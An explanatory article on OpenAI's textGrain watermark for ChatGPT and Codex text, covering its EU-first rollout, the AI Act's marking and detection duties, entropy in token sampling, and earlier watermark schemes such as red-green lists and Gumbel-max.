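# OpenAI's invisible watermark for ChatGPT text

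## What OpenAI announced, and how ChatGPT chooses its words

textGrain is an invisible watermark for the text that OpenAI's language models write. OpenAI is the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and a language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, picking each piece according to probabilities that it computes from everything before it. textGrain tilts those picks slightly, in a pattern that depends on a secret key, a number known only to OpenAI. Someone reading the result sees ordinary prose. A program that has the key, the detector, can test whether the word choices fit the pattern better than chance would explain, and so whether the text probably came from an OpenAI model.

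OpenAI announced the watermark on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. "Provenance" means where content came from and how it was made or edited. The company presented the watermark as its response to the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, which requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. It described text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

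The watermark applies to customers in the EU, but the headline of Graham Barlow's TechRadar opinion piece of 13 October, *ChatGPT will soon start secretly watermarking its answers*, implies that all ChatGPT answers will carry it. Barlow gives the limit within two paragraphs, adding that users in the United States and Britain "won't be affected at all". "Secretly" is also an exaggeration, because OpenAI announced the measure on its own website, though the mark itself is invisible. Other outlets mentioned the limit up front. Engadget's report on the day of the announcement, by Bonk (2026), *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, had the EU in its headline, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) repeated The Verge's wording that the watermark was for EU users only "at first".

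### Who gets the watermark

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Text from ChatGPT and from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, will carry the watermark for eligible users in the EU on all plans, rolling out "over the coming weeks". OpenAI wrote that it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch" and that starting in one region gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback".

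The watermark is off by default in the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models. From 5 October, API customers in any country could switch it on for select models. OpenAI is also working with cloud partners, which offer its models through their own services, to watermark the output customers get there. That too was due within weeks.

Whether text is watermarked therefore depends on the product as well as the place. If a student in Lyon asks ChatGPT to summarize a novel, the summary will carry the watermark once the rollout reaches the student's account, provided the output is eligible. If the same student uses a study app that a start-up built on the API, the text may come from a closely related model but will carry no watermark unless the start-up has turned the feature on. A firm in São Paulo can also choose to have its API text watermarked, even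 though EU law may not apply to it.

### What OpenAI left undefined

The scope of these terms depends heavily on the word "eligible", which OpenAI did not explain. OpenAI applies it to the output ("eligible ChatGPT and Codex text output in the European Union"), while Rijo's summary applies it to the users. Rijo found neither the criteria for eligibility nor the names of the models in OpenAI's documents.

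The geography is loose as well. Barlow took the phrase to mean customers who live in the EU; Bonk's headline has it as text generated in the EU. For a Spanish subscriber on a trip to New York, or an American one in Madrid, the two readings give opposite answers. And Bonk's headline mentions code, where OpenAI's sentence mentions only "text output". Codex produces both program code and explanations of it in prose, and the phrase does not settle whether the code itself carries the mark. (It would be an awkward place to put one, for reasons that come up below.)

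OpenAI made two further promises without a firm schedule. It plans to release the technology as open source, so that others can inspect and use the program, and it said it would update its technical report on textGrain "with additional details in the coming weeks". The report has nine authors, including Xiang Li, Garrett Wen and Weijie Su, according to the citation in *TextSeal2* (2026), a paper about a different text watermark. Coverage in October described both the code release and the fuller report as still to come. That month, outside researchers Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee studied the first version of the report in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), which describes the method mathematically and analyses how well any detector could find the watermark.

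### The state of the rollout

A month after the announcement, Ryuta Hamamoto of the Japanese company TIMEWELL still could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users. Hamamoto's article *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (2026), revised on 6 November 2026, described the watermark's status as "EU-first, rolling out". It reported the same coverage as on 5 October, with ChatGPT and Codex text watermarked only in the EU and watermarking optional for the API everywhere.

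One writer's failure to confirm a rollout is weak evidence of a delay. Users cannot see the watermark, and OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use the detector, so the watermark could be running in somebody's account for weeks without that person being able to tell. OpenAI also had a reason to hurry. Hamamoto, relying on a statement by the rival company Anthropic and on secondary summaries, gives 2 December 2026 as the date by which systems already on the EU market had to comply, a little over eight weeks after the announcement.

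### Tokens and sampling

The technical report is titled *textGrain: Entropy-calibrated watermarking for language model text*. Nearly everything about text watermarks depends on entropy, including why they work well on an essay but poorly on the answer to a sum.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Evening" might be one token, while a rarer word such as "watermarking" might split into two or three. In English a token averages about three quarters of a word, so 200 tokens come to roughly 150 words. Other languages split differently. Hamamoto warns against applying English token counts to Japanese, and the same caution seems sensible for a watermark that starts in the European Union, which has 24 official languages.

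For every token, the model repeats one cycle:

1. It takes in the whole text so far, meaning the user's question and whatever part of the answer already exists.
2. It computes the next-token distribution, a list that gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. The probabilities add up to one.
3. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This is sampling.
4. The new token joins the text, and the cycle starts again.

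The cycle is fast. On the day of the watermark announcement, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, said that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol would speed up for subscribers from 30 tokens a second to 50, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *ChatGPT推出文字水印，GPT-6提速50%* (2026). At 50 tokens a second, a model writes a 150-word paragraph in four seconds, making 200 separate draws.

Suppose the text so far is "The evening was", and the model gives "warm" and "quiet" a probability of 0.25 each, and "long", "cold", "still" and "clear" 0.125 each. (These numbers are invented, and a real distribution also includes many unlikely tokens.) Placed end to end, the six probabilities fill a ruler that runs from 0 to 1. "Warm" takes the stretch from 0 to 0.25, "quiet" the stretch from 0.25 to 0.5, and the other four an eighth of the ruler each, in the order given. To draw the next token, the computer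 generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains that number. A draw of 0.41 gives "The evening was quiet", and 0.80 gives "The evening was still".

This is why two people who ask ChatGPT the same question usually get differently worded answers. The distribution at the first step may be the same for both, but the random numbers differ, and once one word differs, every later distribution can too.

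Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98 and "located" and "the" 0.01 each. Every number below 0.98, including 0.41 and 0.80, now gives "Paris". The draw still takes place, but it rarely affects which word is chosen.

### Entropy

Entropy puts a number on the difference between those two situations. For a next-token distribution P, in which token w has probability P(w), the definition that Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee use is

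H(P) = − Σ P(w) log P(w),

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. The base of the logarithm only sets the unit. With base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit is the entropy of a fair coin toss. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee use the natural logarithm, which makes every value smaller by a factor of about 0.69 and changes nothing else.

Since −log₂ P(w) equals log₂(1/P(w)), entropy is the average "surprise" of the tokens, log₂(1/P(w)), with each token weighted by its probability. Surprise is small for a likely token and large for an unlikely one. The sums for the two examples are as follows.

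| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Surprise in bits | Probability × surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | Paris | 0.98 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| | located | 0.01 | 6.644 | 0.066 |
| | the | 0.01 | 6.644 | 0.066 |
| | **Entropy** | | | **0.16** |
| The evening was | warm, quiet | 0.25 each | 2 each | 0.5 each, 1.0 together |
| | long, cold, still, clear | 0.125 each | 3 each | 0.375 each, 1.5 together |
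| | **Entropy** | | | **2.5** |

The open choice has about fifteen times the entropy of the near-certain one. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely words that would make a choice just as open, which is 5.7 for the step with 2.5 bits and 1.1 for the step with 0.16 bits. Entropy is zero when a single token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum is 16.6 bits, far more than any sensible text reaches.

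Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also use a cruder measure, one minus the probability of the most likely token. This is the chance of drawing any other token, which is 0.02 after "The capital of France is" and 0.75 after "The evening was".

A simple watermark could take the number that decides the draw on the ruler from a secret key instead of an ordinary random number generator. A detector with the key could then recompute the number and check whether it fits the word that was chosen. The word "still" fits only numbers between 0.75 and 0.875, an eighth of the ruler, so it reveals 3 bits of information about the number, exactly the surprise of the word. A match there is some evidence of the watermark. "Paris" fits any number in the first 98 per cent of the ruler, so it reveals only 0.03 bits, and nearly any key would match. Entropy is the average information a token reveals about the number behind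 it, so it caps the evidence that this kind of watermark can leave at one step. textGrain's method is more elaborate, but entropy limits it too.

The bits add up over a passage. A hundred steps as open as "The evening was" have 250 bits in total, compared with 16 for a hundred steps like "The capital of France is". This is the basic reason long passages are easier to test than short ones, and why OpenAI's detection rates were lower for mathematics than for psychology, where a writer has more ways to phrase things.

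Entropy depends on the context in which the model chooses a word. "Paris" is almost forced after "The capital of France is" but is one of hundreds of possibilities after "Last summer we went to". Hamamoto's example of a forced step is the word after "Barack". Program code, strings of proper names and short greetings contain many such steps, which would make code hard to watermark. Pushing a model away from its most likely word at such a step would also damage the text, since the alternatives are mostly wrong. *A Trustworthy Watermarking Framework for LLM-Generated Food Safety Content* (2026) describes a system that computes the entropy before every token and, wherever it falls below a set threshold, skips the watermark and samples as usual. The skipped steps are typically technical terms and fixed expressions.

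The entropy also depends on settings that a developer can change. The best known is temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one. "Warm" and "quiet" then rise from 0.25 to 0.33 each, the other four words fall from 0.125 to 0.083 each, and the entropy drops from 2.5 bits to 2.25. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the most likely token every time, so the choice is no longer random. Hamamoto notes that Anthropic warns that the text watermark on its model Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not appear reliably if someone changes temperature or similar settings from their defaults.

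### What "invisible" means

Some invisible text watermarks use hidden characters. The Unicode standard for digital text includes a "zero-width space", which takes up no room on the screen, and letters from other alphabets that look the same as Latin ones. A program can insert these in a pattern, or vary the spacing between words. Such marks are easy to add and about as easy to remove. A find-and-replace removes them, and converting the file to another format or pasting the text through a program that tidies it up may remove them by accident.

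textGrain uses nothing of the kind. OpenAI adds no visible marks and no special characters, Rijo reports; the signal lies entirely in which words the model picked. A tool that hunts for hidden characters will therefore find nothing to take out. The mark goes along when someone copies an answer into an email or saves it as plain text. It should even survive printing the page and typing it out again by hand, because the typist reproduces the words and the words are all there is. Anthropic says the same of the watermark in its Claude models: being part of the text, it travels when someone copies and pastes it elsewhere.

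Metadata, by contrast, is information that a file stores alongside its content, such as which tool created an image and when. OpenAI attaches metadata to its images under C2PA, an industry standard that adds a digital signature so that others can check who supplied the information. Signed metadata can hold far more detail than a watermark, but it is easy to lose. OpenAI says that people can strip it out, that it can disappear when a file is uploaded or downloaded, and that changing the format, resizing the image or taking a screenshot can break it. Since May 2026 the company has therefore also embedded SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, in the picture itself. OpenAI says this watermark may still show where an image came from if the metadata is missing.

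Metadata is even weaker for chatbot text, because often there is no file. When a user copies three sentences from a chat window into a form, any label stored with the original page is left behind. Word choice is one of the few things that can still carry a signal, but a paragraph has perhaps 150 words and anyone can change them. A watermark in a photograph can spread over millions of pixels that nobody will edit one by one. OpenAI said it treats text separately from images and audio because of "how easily it can be rewritten, translated, or edited".

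No single word shows that an answer is watermarked. "Quiet" is a normal choice after "The evening was" with or without textGrain, and so is each word that follows. The pattern appears only across many choices, and only someone with the key can detect it, by computing which words textGrain favored at each point.

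## Why OpenAI held back a text watermark, and what European law changed

OpenAI was working on a text watermark before it released ChatGPT. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, began working on the problem there in 2022. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces a family of watermarks, including Anthropic's own, to Aaronson's proposal. These watermarks change only the source of the random numbers used to choose between words.

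In the meantime, OpenAI released a different kind of detection tool in 2023, a classifier that judges from a passage's style whether an AI wrote it. The company withdrew it within months because of its "low rate of accuracy" (TechCrunch, 2024). A style-based classifier has no key or planted pattern to test for, so it relies on habits of phrasing that people can have too. Anthropic mentions how often AI models use the word "quietly", for example. A watermark detector avoids that problem, but it works only on text from models that add the watermark. A detector for ChatGPT's watermark would miss an essay from another company's chatbot.

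### The watermark that stayed in the drawer

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's text watermark and matching detector had been ready for about a year, and that its staff disagreed about releasing them. According to The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, releasing them seemed the responsible thing to do but could cost the company money.

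Several figures from the Journal's story still circulate, often without their conditions. The best known is that the watermark was "99.9% effective", which Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* attributes to OpenAI's internal documents. This is presumably the share of marked passages that the detector recognised. The reported figure comes without a passage length or a false positive rate, and a detection rate means little without them. For example, a detector that reported a watermark in every text would catch 100% of the marked ones. The 99.9% is therefore not enough to conclude that the older watermark was better than textGrain, even though OpenAI's figures for textGrain are much lower.

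The other figures come from two April 2023 surveys, which Willison (2024) quotes from the Journal. In a worldwide survey commissioned by OpenAI, people supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. OpenAI also surveyed ChatGPT users, and 69% of them believed that cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations. That figure measures what users expected of detection tools in general, not an error rate. They may well have been thinking of style-based classifiers, since those were the tools they were most likely to have encountered.

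Nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users surveyed said they would use it less if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn't. Search Engine Journal left out the part about the rival, which makes the answer sound like an objection to watermarks in general. The question was partly about switching to a rival, and users were predicting their behavior before any of them had used a watermarked ChatGPT. The mention of a rival matters for what happened later, because a law that binds every provider in a market leaves users few unwatermarked rivals to switch to.

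### The reasons OpenAI gave

In public, OpenAI cited other concerns. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the method was "technically promising" but had risks that the company was still weighing while it researched alternatives. These risks included "susceptibility to circumvention by bad actors" and a disproportionate effect on "groups like non-English speakers".

OpenAI said in an update to its blog that the watermark held up against simple paraphrasing, but that anyone could defeat it by having another AI model reword the text. This is a good reason not to rely on a watermark against a determined cheat or propagandist, but a weaker reason to go without one, since plenty of people paste a chatbot's answer unchanged.

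BTW Media's *OpenAI's text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* reports, from OpenAI's update, a concern that watermarking might discourage non-native speakers from using AI as a writing tool. The detector tests for a keyed pattern rather than style, so it wouldn't mistake a non-native speaker's own English for a machine's. But suppose a Portuguese engineer drafts a report and has ChatGPT rewrite it in fluent English. The detector would correctly find a mark, which a reader could wrongly treat as a sign of cheating. A colleague who grew up with English wouldn't face that risk. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* likewise described OpenAI as reluctant to harm people who use its models for benign purposes.

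The evidence that competition was a motive comes from the user survey and press accounts of the internal debate, not from the spokesperson, who named two other risks. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, argued openly that the only company to watermark its text would lose customers and catch few cheats, because people who want to cheat can choose among several capable models that leave no mark. This objection seems the hardest of the three to answer by engineering, because it would apply even to a perfect watermark.

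Meanwhile, OpenAI kept marking other media. It dates its provenance work to 2024, when it began adding metadata to images from its generator DALL-E 3, and it extended its watermarking to audio on 31 July 2026. On 12 August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) still described OpenAI's watermarking as mainly for images and audio. OpenAI began watermarking text in October "to comply with the EU AI Act", according to a one-line update to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

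### What Article 50(2) requires

OpenAI had to comply with a three-sentence rule, which the European Commission's *Article 50* gives in the version that has applied since July 2026. The first sentence requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs "in a machine-readable format" and make it possible to detect that an AI generated or manipulated them. The second sets a quality standard, and the third lists exceptions.

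A "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that the company's location doesn't matter, so OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT even though it is American. A start-up that sells a study app under its own name would likewise seem to be the provider of that app, even if OpenAI's API generates all of its text. This fits the API's opt-in arrangement. Rijo quotes OpenAI as letting customers "decide how watermarking fits their transparency obligations", though a customer who decides wrongly carries the legal risk.

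The Act also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output. A firm in São Paulo that generates marketing copy for a client in Lisbon may therefore have a reason to switch on the watermark.

In its non-binding guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) defines "text" narrowly, as characters or numbers in a sequence that humans can read for meaning. Text that a person and an AI wrote together counts as synthetic. The Commission excludes single words, captions and similar snippets, as well as source code, comments that form an integral part of the code, and anything that passes only between machines. The reasoning that an AI agent works through before answering needs no mark either. These exclusions make OpenAI's vagueness about Codex less important. The Commission doesn't expect a watermark in the programs that Codex writes, but a prose explanation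 addressed to the user is ordinary text.

"Machine-readable" means that software can find and extract the mark without human help. A provider may also print "Written by AI" under an answer, but this visible label doesn't replace the hidden mark. A separate paragraph, Article 50(4), covers visible labels. It requires organisations and professionals who publish AI text on matters of public interest to disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

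The Act makes "detectable" a separate duty from marking. The Commission writes in the guidelines that marking without an available means of detection does not comply, so a company could not satisfy the Act by watermarking every answer and keeping the detector to itself. OpenAI opened applications for access to its detector on the same day it announced the watermark.

### Feasibility and editing

The quality standard is that technical solutions be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Act with the documents that interpret it, sets out the Commission's definitions:

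- An effective solution detects its own marks and enables people to identify AI content.
- A reliable one distinguishes AI content from other content accurately, across a variety of content.
- A robust one still does so "under varying conditions".
- An interoperable one works across different companies' systems and tools.

The words "technically feasible" soften all four requirements. A provider may take into account the limitations of each type of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The allowance for content limitations helps text more than any other medium, because of the length and entropy problems described above. Cost is a weaker justification. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act*, another law firm's analysis, notes that cost can be considered when assessing proportionality but is not an exemption by itself.

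The third sentence lifts the duty where an AI system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or where it does not substantially change the user's input or its meaning. It also exempts systems authorised by law to detect and prosecute crime. Orrick lists the Commission's examples of standard editing, which include correcting grammar and spelling, light polishing and reformatting. The Commission does not count summaries, translations, or rewrites that change style, structure and meaning.

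A chatbot may do all of these in one conversation, and no sharp line separates polishing from rewriting. A text watermark follows a roughly similar boundary, because the signal can sit only in words that the model chose. Anthropic explains that a proofread text contains few such words, perhaps too few for the detector to register, whereas the model chooses all the words in a translation. But Axios reported Anthropic's warning that text may trigger its detector even if a person used Claude only to proofread or format it. The exception removes the obligation to mark such text but does not forbid a provider to mark it.

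### The Code of Practice

The legal requirement is only three sentences long, which gives engineers little to work from, so the EU had independent experts write a more detailed document. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann et al., 2026) was ready for signature in June 2026. It generally calls for two layers of marking: digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark.

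A company's obligations for text depend on the text's format and length. A PDF, Word document or HTML page can hold metadata, so it needs both metadata and a watermark. Text in a chat window, which the Code calls "free-form text", can't hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark. "Very short text", which Orrick gives as anything under 200 tokens, needs no watermark. Above that length the watermark is mandatory, though Bontcheva and colleagues concede that it may be less reliable than in very long text.

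Many chatbot replies are shorter than the Code's minimum of roughly 150 words. That minimum probably also explains why OpenAI reported test results for passages of that length. Article 50(2) has no explicit exception for short text, and the Commission's guidelines exempt only very brief outputs such as single words and captions, so a 100-word reply is exempt under the Code but not under the guidelines. A company that has signed the Code can cite it to justify leaving such a reply unmarked, while a company that hasn't signed would have to make its own argument.

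Under the Code, signatories must generally offer their detectors free to the public, but for free-form text they may restrict access to verified experts, because a weak signal can produce misleading results. This restriction is supposed to last only until better methods arrive. Signatories also have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for instance through a shared service or a public signal in the content that identifies which company's detector to use. At present, somebody with an anonymous text may have to try one provider's detector after another.

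Signing is voluntary. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). By 18 November the total was 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Article 50(2) still applies to them if they offer systems in the EU, but their absence is relevant to Willison's old objection that people who want unmarked text may find it elsewhere.

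Signing the Code makes enforcement more predictable for a company. In *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the European Commission promises that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code. Companies that choose another route have to show that their measures are adequate, and the Commission warns that different national authorities will judge this case by case. However, Bontcheva and colleagues state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

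### Deadlines and fines

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking and detection duty, the only part of the article with a later deadline. Nobody has to label content from before August.

The December date comes from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the marking duty would otherwise have applied to every provider at once. The Commission had proposed a six-month grace period, until 2 February 2027 (CMS, *Digital omnibus on AI*), but the final law allowed four months.

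The grace period applies to "systems", but it isn't clear whether a product that keeps its name and changes its model several times a year is one system or several. Anthropic counts by model. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, it commits to marking any model launched in the EU on or after 2 August from its first day, and to adding the watermark to older models during the transition. Counting by product would make ChatGPT an old system whichever model it runs, and OpenAI's timetable of "the coming weeks" from 5 October could then fit inside the grace period.

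Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office has jurisdiction when one company supplies both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

### One rule, two maps

Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026, about eight weeks before OpenAI, and gave the same legal reason. The watermark applies to supported Claude models in Anthropic's own apps, in its API and through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google, in every country where Claude is available. Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a "durable way to scope it by region", and it is still evaluating other approaches. In *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*, Information Age expected at the time that OpenAI would also apply its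 watermark worldwide.

OpenAI is keeping its watermark regional for now out of caution. It says it wants to learn from real-world use, and that views about the benefits and responsible uses of text watermarks "are still developing". Anthropic says in effect that it can't easily leave other regions out. Neither company argues that the Act requires marking outside Europe.

The argument for marking text everywhere is that text crosses borders. Suppose a public relations firm in Chicago writes a press release with ChatGPT and a news site in Dublin publishes it. An Irish reader has the same interest in knowing where the text came from as if the firm were in Cork, but OpenAI's default leaves it unmarked. The Commission describes the people the rule protects as everyone likely to be exposed to the content, which means its readers. Article 50(2) itself refers to "the outputs of the AI system" and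 doesn't limit them to outputs for European users. Read literally, that seems to conflict with OpenAI's default. But a regulator would probably hesitate to demand a European watermark in an American's private chat with an American company's product, and the Commission's published answers don't address whether the rule extends that far.

The regional approach also has a commercial case, although OpenAI has not made it. Competitors in the EU have the same duty to mark their text, so the situation described in OpenAI's 2023 survey, with ChatGPT marked and a rival unmarked, should be less common there. The EU rule does not protect a company that marks its text in the United States, where Anthropic has accepted the risk that the survey asked about.

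For smaller companies, the difference between the APIs may matter more than the difference in geography. A Belgian start-up that builds on a supported Claude model normally gets watermarked text without doing anything, but if it builds on OpenAI's API and its developers don't know about Article 50, it gets unmarked text. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage model suppliers to add the watermark at the model level, so that businesses using their models can comply more easily. Anthropic's arrangement is closer to this, though it leaves developers outside Europe with less choice.

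### Can a mark that fades satisfy the Act?

OpenAI is most vulnerable on the Code's requirement that marks be "robust". Marks must withstand ordinary processing, such as substituting words, inserting and deleting characters, paraphrasing, translating a text into another language and back, and printing and scanning it. Signatories must also test their marks against deliberate attempts to remove or forge them. In OpenAI's own tests, changing a quarter of the words cut the detection rate to 17%. If robustness meant surviving everything on the Code's list, textGrain would fail, and so probably would any other text watermark now in use.

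The requirement applies only as far as is technically feasible. The Code makes the watermark mandatory for longer text in the same passage that describes it as less reliable, and it allows restricted detectors to compensate. It would therefore be odd if a company that followed the Code were in breach because its watermark showed the expected weakness. A study for the European Commission (2026), from May, defined robustness partly as "resilience to editing" and called the existing techniques for marking AI text promising, which suggests that they still need work.

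This defence has limits. Bontcheva and colleagues have companies assess the quality of all their marking techniques together, so a picture's watermark can make up for stripped metadata. Chat text has no second layer of marking. A standard tied to the state of the art also rises as the technology improves. Rijo quotes OpenAI as having found that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested. That claim has legal as well as commercial value, because a provider whose mark performs about as well as any available can say that nothing better was feasible. If a competitor produced a watermark that survived paraphrasing, the same 17% would be much harder to defend.

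A strict regulator could also ask why a provider doesn't keep a log of its outputs and compare suspicious texts with it. This could identify a passage even after edits had made the watermark undetectable. The Code mentions logging as possibly appropriate for text, but leaves it optional for signatories, partly because of privacy, and does not accept it as a substitute for a watermark.

Faegre Drinker's lawyers conclude that the Commission's guidelines do not fully resolve the difficulty with text, and that how strict the rule is at first will depend on how individual authorities enforce it. The Code requires companies to measure error rates on texts of different lengths and subjects, but it sets no minimum detection rate for those authorities to apply. Until the AI Office endorses common benchmarks, signatories may test and report against their own.

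## Earlier ways of hiding a signal in word choice

Researchers worked out how to watermark a language model's text well before any law required it. textGrain draws on several designs from 2022 to 2024, all of which have the same basic structure. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) divides it into a source of keyed random numbers, a rule that uses those numbers to choose the next token, and a score that the detector computes. The designs differ mainly in the rule for choosing tokens.

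### Keyed random numbers

Pseudorandom numbers look random but are determined entirely by an input. A watermark gets them from a hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length and a slightly different input into an unrelated number. Before generating each token, the program hashes the secret key together with the last few tokens of the text, then uses the result to compute a pseudorandom number for every token in the vocabulary.

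Suppose an answer so far ends in "and the evening was", with each word a single token. Hashing these four tokens with the key might give "quiet" the number 0.83 and "warm" the number 0.12. The program picks "quiet" because the rule favors high numbers. Given the passage later, the detector finds the same four tokens before "quiet", hashes them with the same key and gets 0.83 again. In unmarked text, about half of all tokens have a number above 0.5, so the detector checks whether the numbers are unusually high across the whole passage.

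The detector needs neither the language model nor the user's prompt, even though the model's probabilities depend on the prompt and the detector can't reconstruct them without it. When a reader of his blog asked about this in 2026, Aaronson replied in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that working without the prompt was in some sense the main technical problem his scheme had solved. The scheme uses the key to favor certain short runs of tokens whatever the prompt was, so a detector with the key can find the evidence in the text alone. Someone without the key would have to break the cryptography to tell these choices from ordinary random ones.

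A designer has to decide how many preceding tokens to hash. If the window is a single token, the key favors the same words after every "the", which could become noticeable over a long text. A longer window makes the mark more fragile, because changing one token also changes the hash at every later position whose window includes it. Aaronson's prototype scored runs of five tokens, the candidate and the four before it, so one edit could spoil five positions. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he suggested keeping the run shorter than K if editors are likely to change one word in K, and otherwise making it as long as possible.

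### Red-green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, use the keyed numbers to divide the vocabulary. Their simplest version repeats three steps:

1. The program hashes the previous token.
2. It uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list of equal size.
3. It samples the next token from the green list only.

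A person who doesn't know the lists picks a green token about half the time, so the chance of writing 16 green tokens in a row is 1 in 65,536. The rule makes detection easy but damages the text. For example, the program can't write "Obama" after "Barack" if "Obama" is on the red list at that point.

The version that became influential only nudges the model toward green tokens. A language model first gives every token a raw score, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The watermark adds a constant δ to the logit of each green token, which multiplies that token's weight by e^δ. Writing P(w) for the original probability of token w and P(green) for the total probability of all green tokens, the new probabilities are

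- e^δ × P(w) / C for a green token,
- P(w) / C for a red token,

where C = 1 + (e^δ − 1) × P(green) makes them add up to one again.

In the earlier example, "The evening was" continued with "warm" or "quiet" (0.25 each) or with "long", "cold", "still" or "clear" (0.125 each). If "quiet", "long" and "clear" are green and δ is 2, so that e^δ is about 7.4, the probability of "quiet" rises from 0.25 to 0.44 and that of "warm" falls from 0.25 to 0.06. The chance of a green token rises from 50% to 88%.

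The detector recreates the list for each position, counts the green tokens and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the green share of the vocabulary. The top line is the surplus of green tokens over what chance would give. The bottom line is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the count normally strays from its average. For 130 green tokens out of 200, with half the vocabulary green, the surplus is 30 and z = 30/√50, about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000. The passage would count as watermarked.

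Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested their watermark with δ = 2 on about 500 texts of 200 tokens each. The watermarked texts had 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts. Most of those it missed had low entropy and were typically passages that the model had memorised from human writing. It missed none of the 375 texts with the highest entropy. The detector would probably catch a smaller share of texts from today's chatbots, because the test used a small model, OPT-1.3B. Dathathri and colleagues point out that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further.

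The low false positive rate also depends on each token having an independent chance of being green, and repetition breaks this assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", each repetition of the full name adds another green token, so a human-written article about him could set off the detector. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair of tokens only once.

### What "unbiased" means

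A watermark must shift the probabilities of the next token for a given key and context, or there would be nothing to detect, but it can leave them unchanged on average across keys. Xiang Li, first author of the textGrain report, explained this to the journalist 樊 (2026) in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. His example was a sentence about the weather that is equally likely to end in "warm" or "cold". If half of all keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, the average is still 50%. A watermark is unbiased if this property holds for every token and every distribution.

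Red-green lists with a nudge bias the model's word choice. After "The capital of France is", the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.98 and "located" and "the" 0.01 each. If "Paris" is red and both alternatives are green, a nudge of δ = 2 lowers "Paris" to 0.87. If the colors are reversed, "Paris" rises only to 0.997, because it was already close to certain. The two cases average 0.93, below the original 0.98, so the watermark makes the alternatives more common. A smaller δ would reduce the bias but leave fewer surplus green tokens for the detector to count.

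### Gumbel-max

Aaronson's scheme, which OpenAI never released, shows that a watermark need not have this bias. Its name comes from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like but lopsided curve that appears when one rewrites the rule with logarithms. The program gives every token w a keyed number U(w) between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the largest value of

U(w)^(1/P(w)).

Suppose the model gives "warm" a probability of 0.7 and "quiet" 0.3, and the key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.8. "Warm" scores 0.5^(1/0.7), about 0.37, and "quiet" scores 0.8^(1/0.3), about 0.48. "Quiet" has the higher score, so it is chosen even though it is the less likely word. Because of the exponent, the smaller a token's probability, the closer its number has to be to 1 for it to be chosen.

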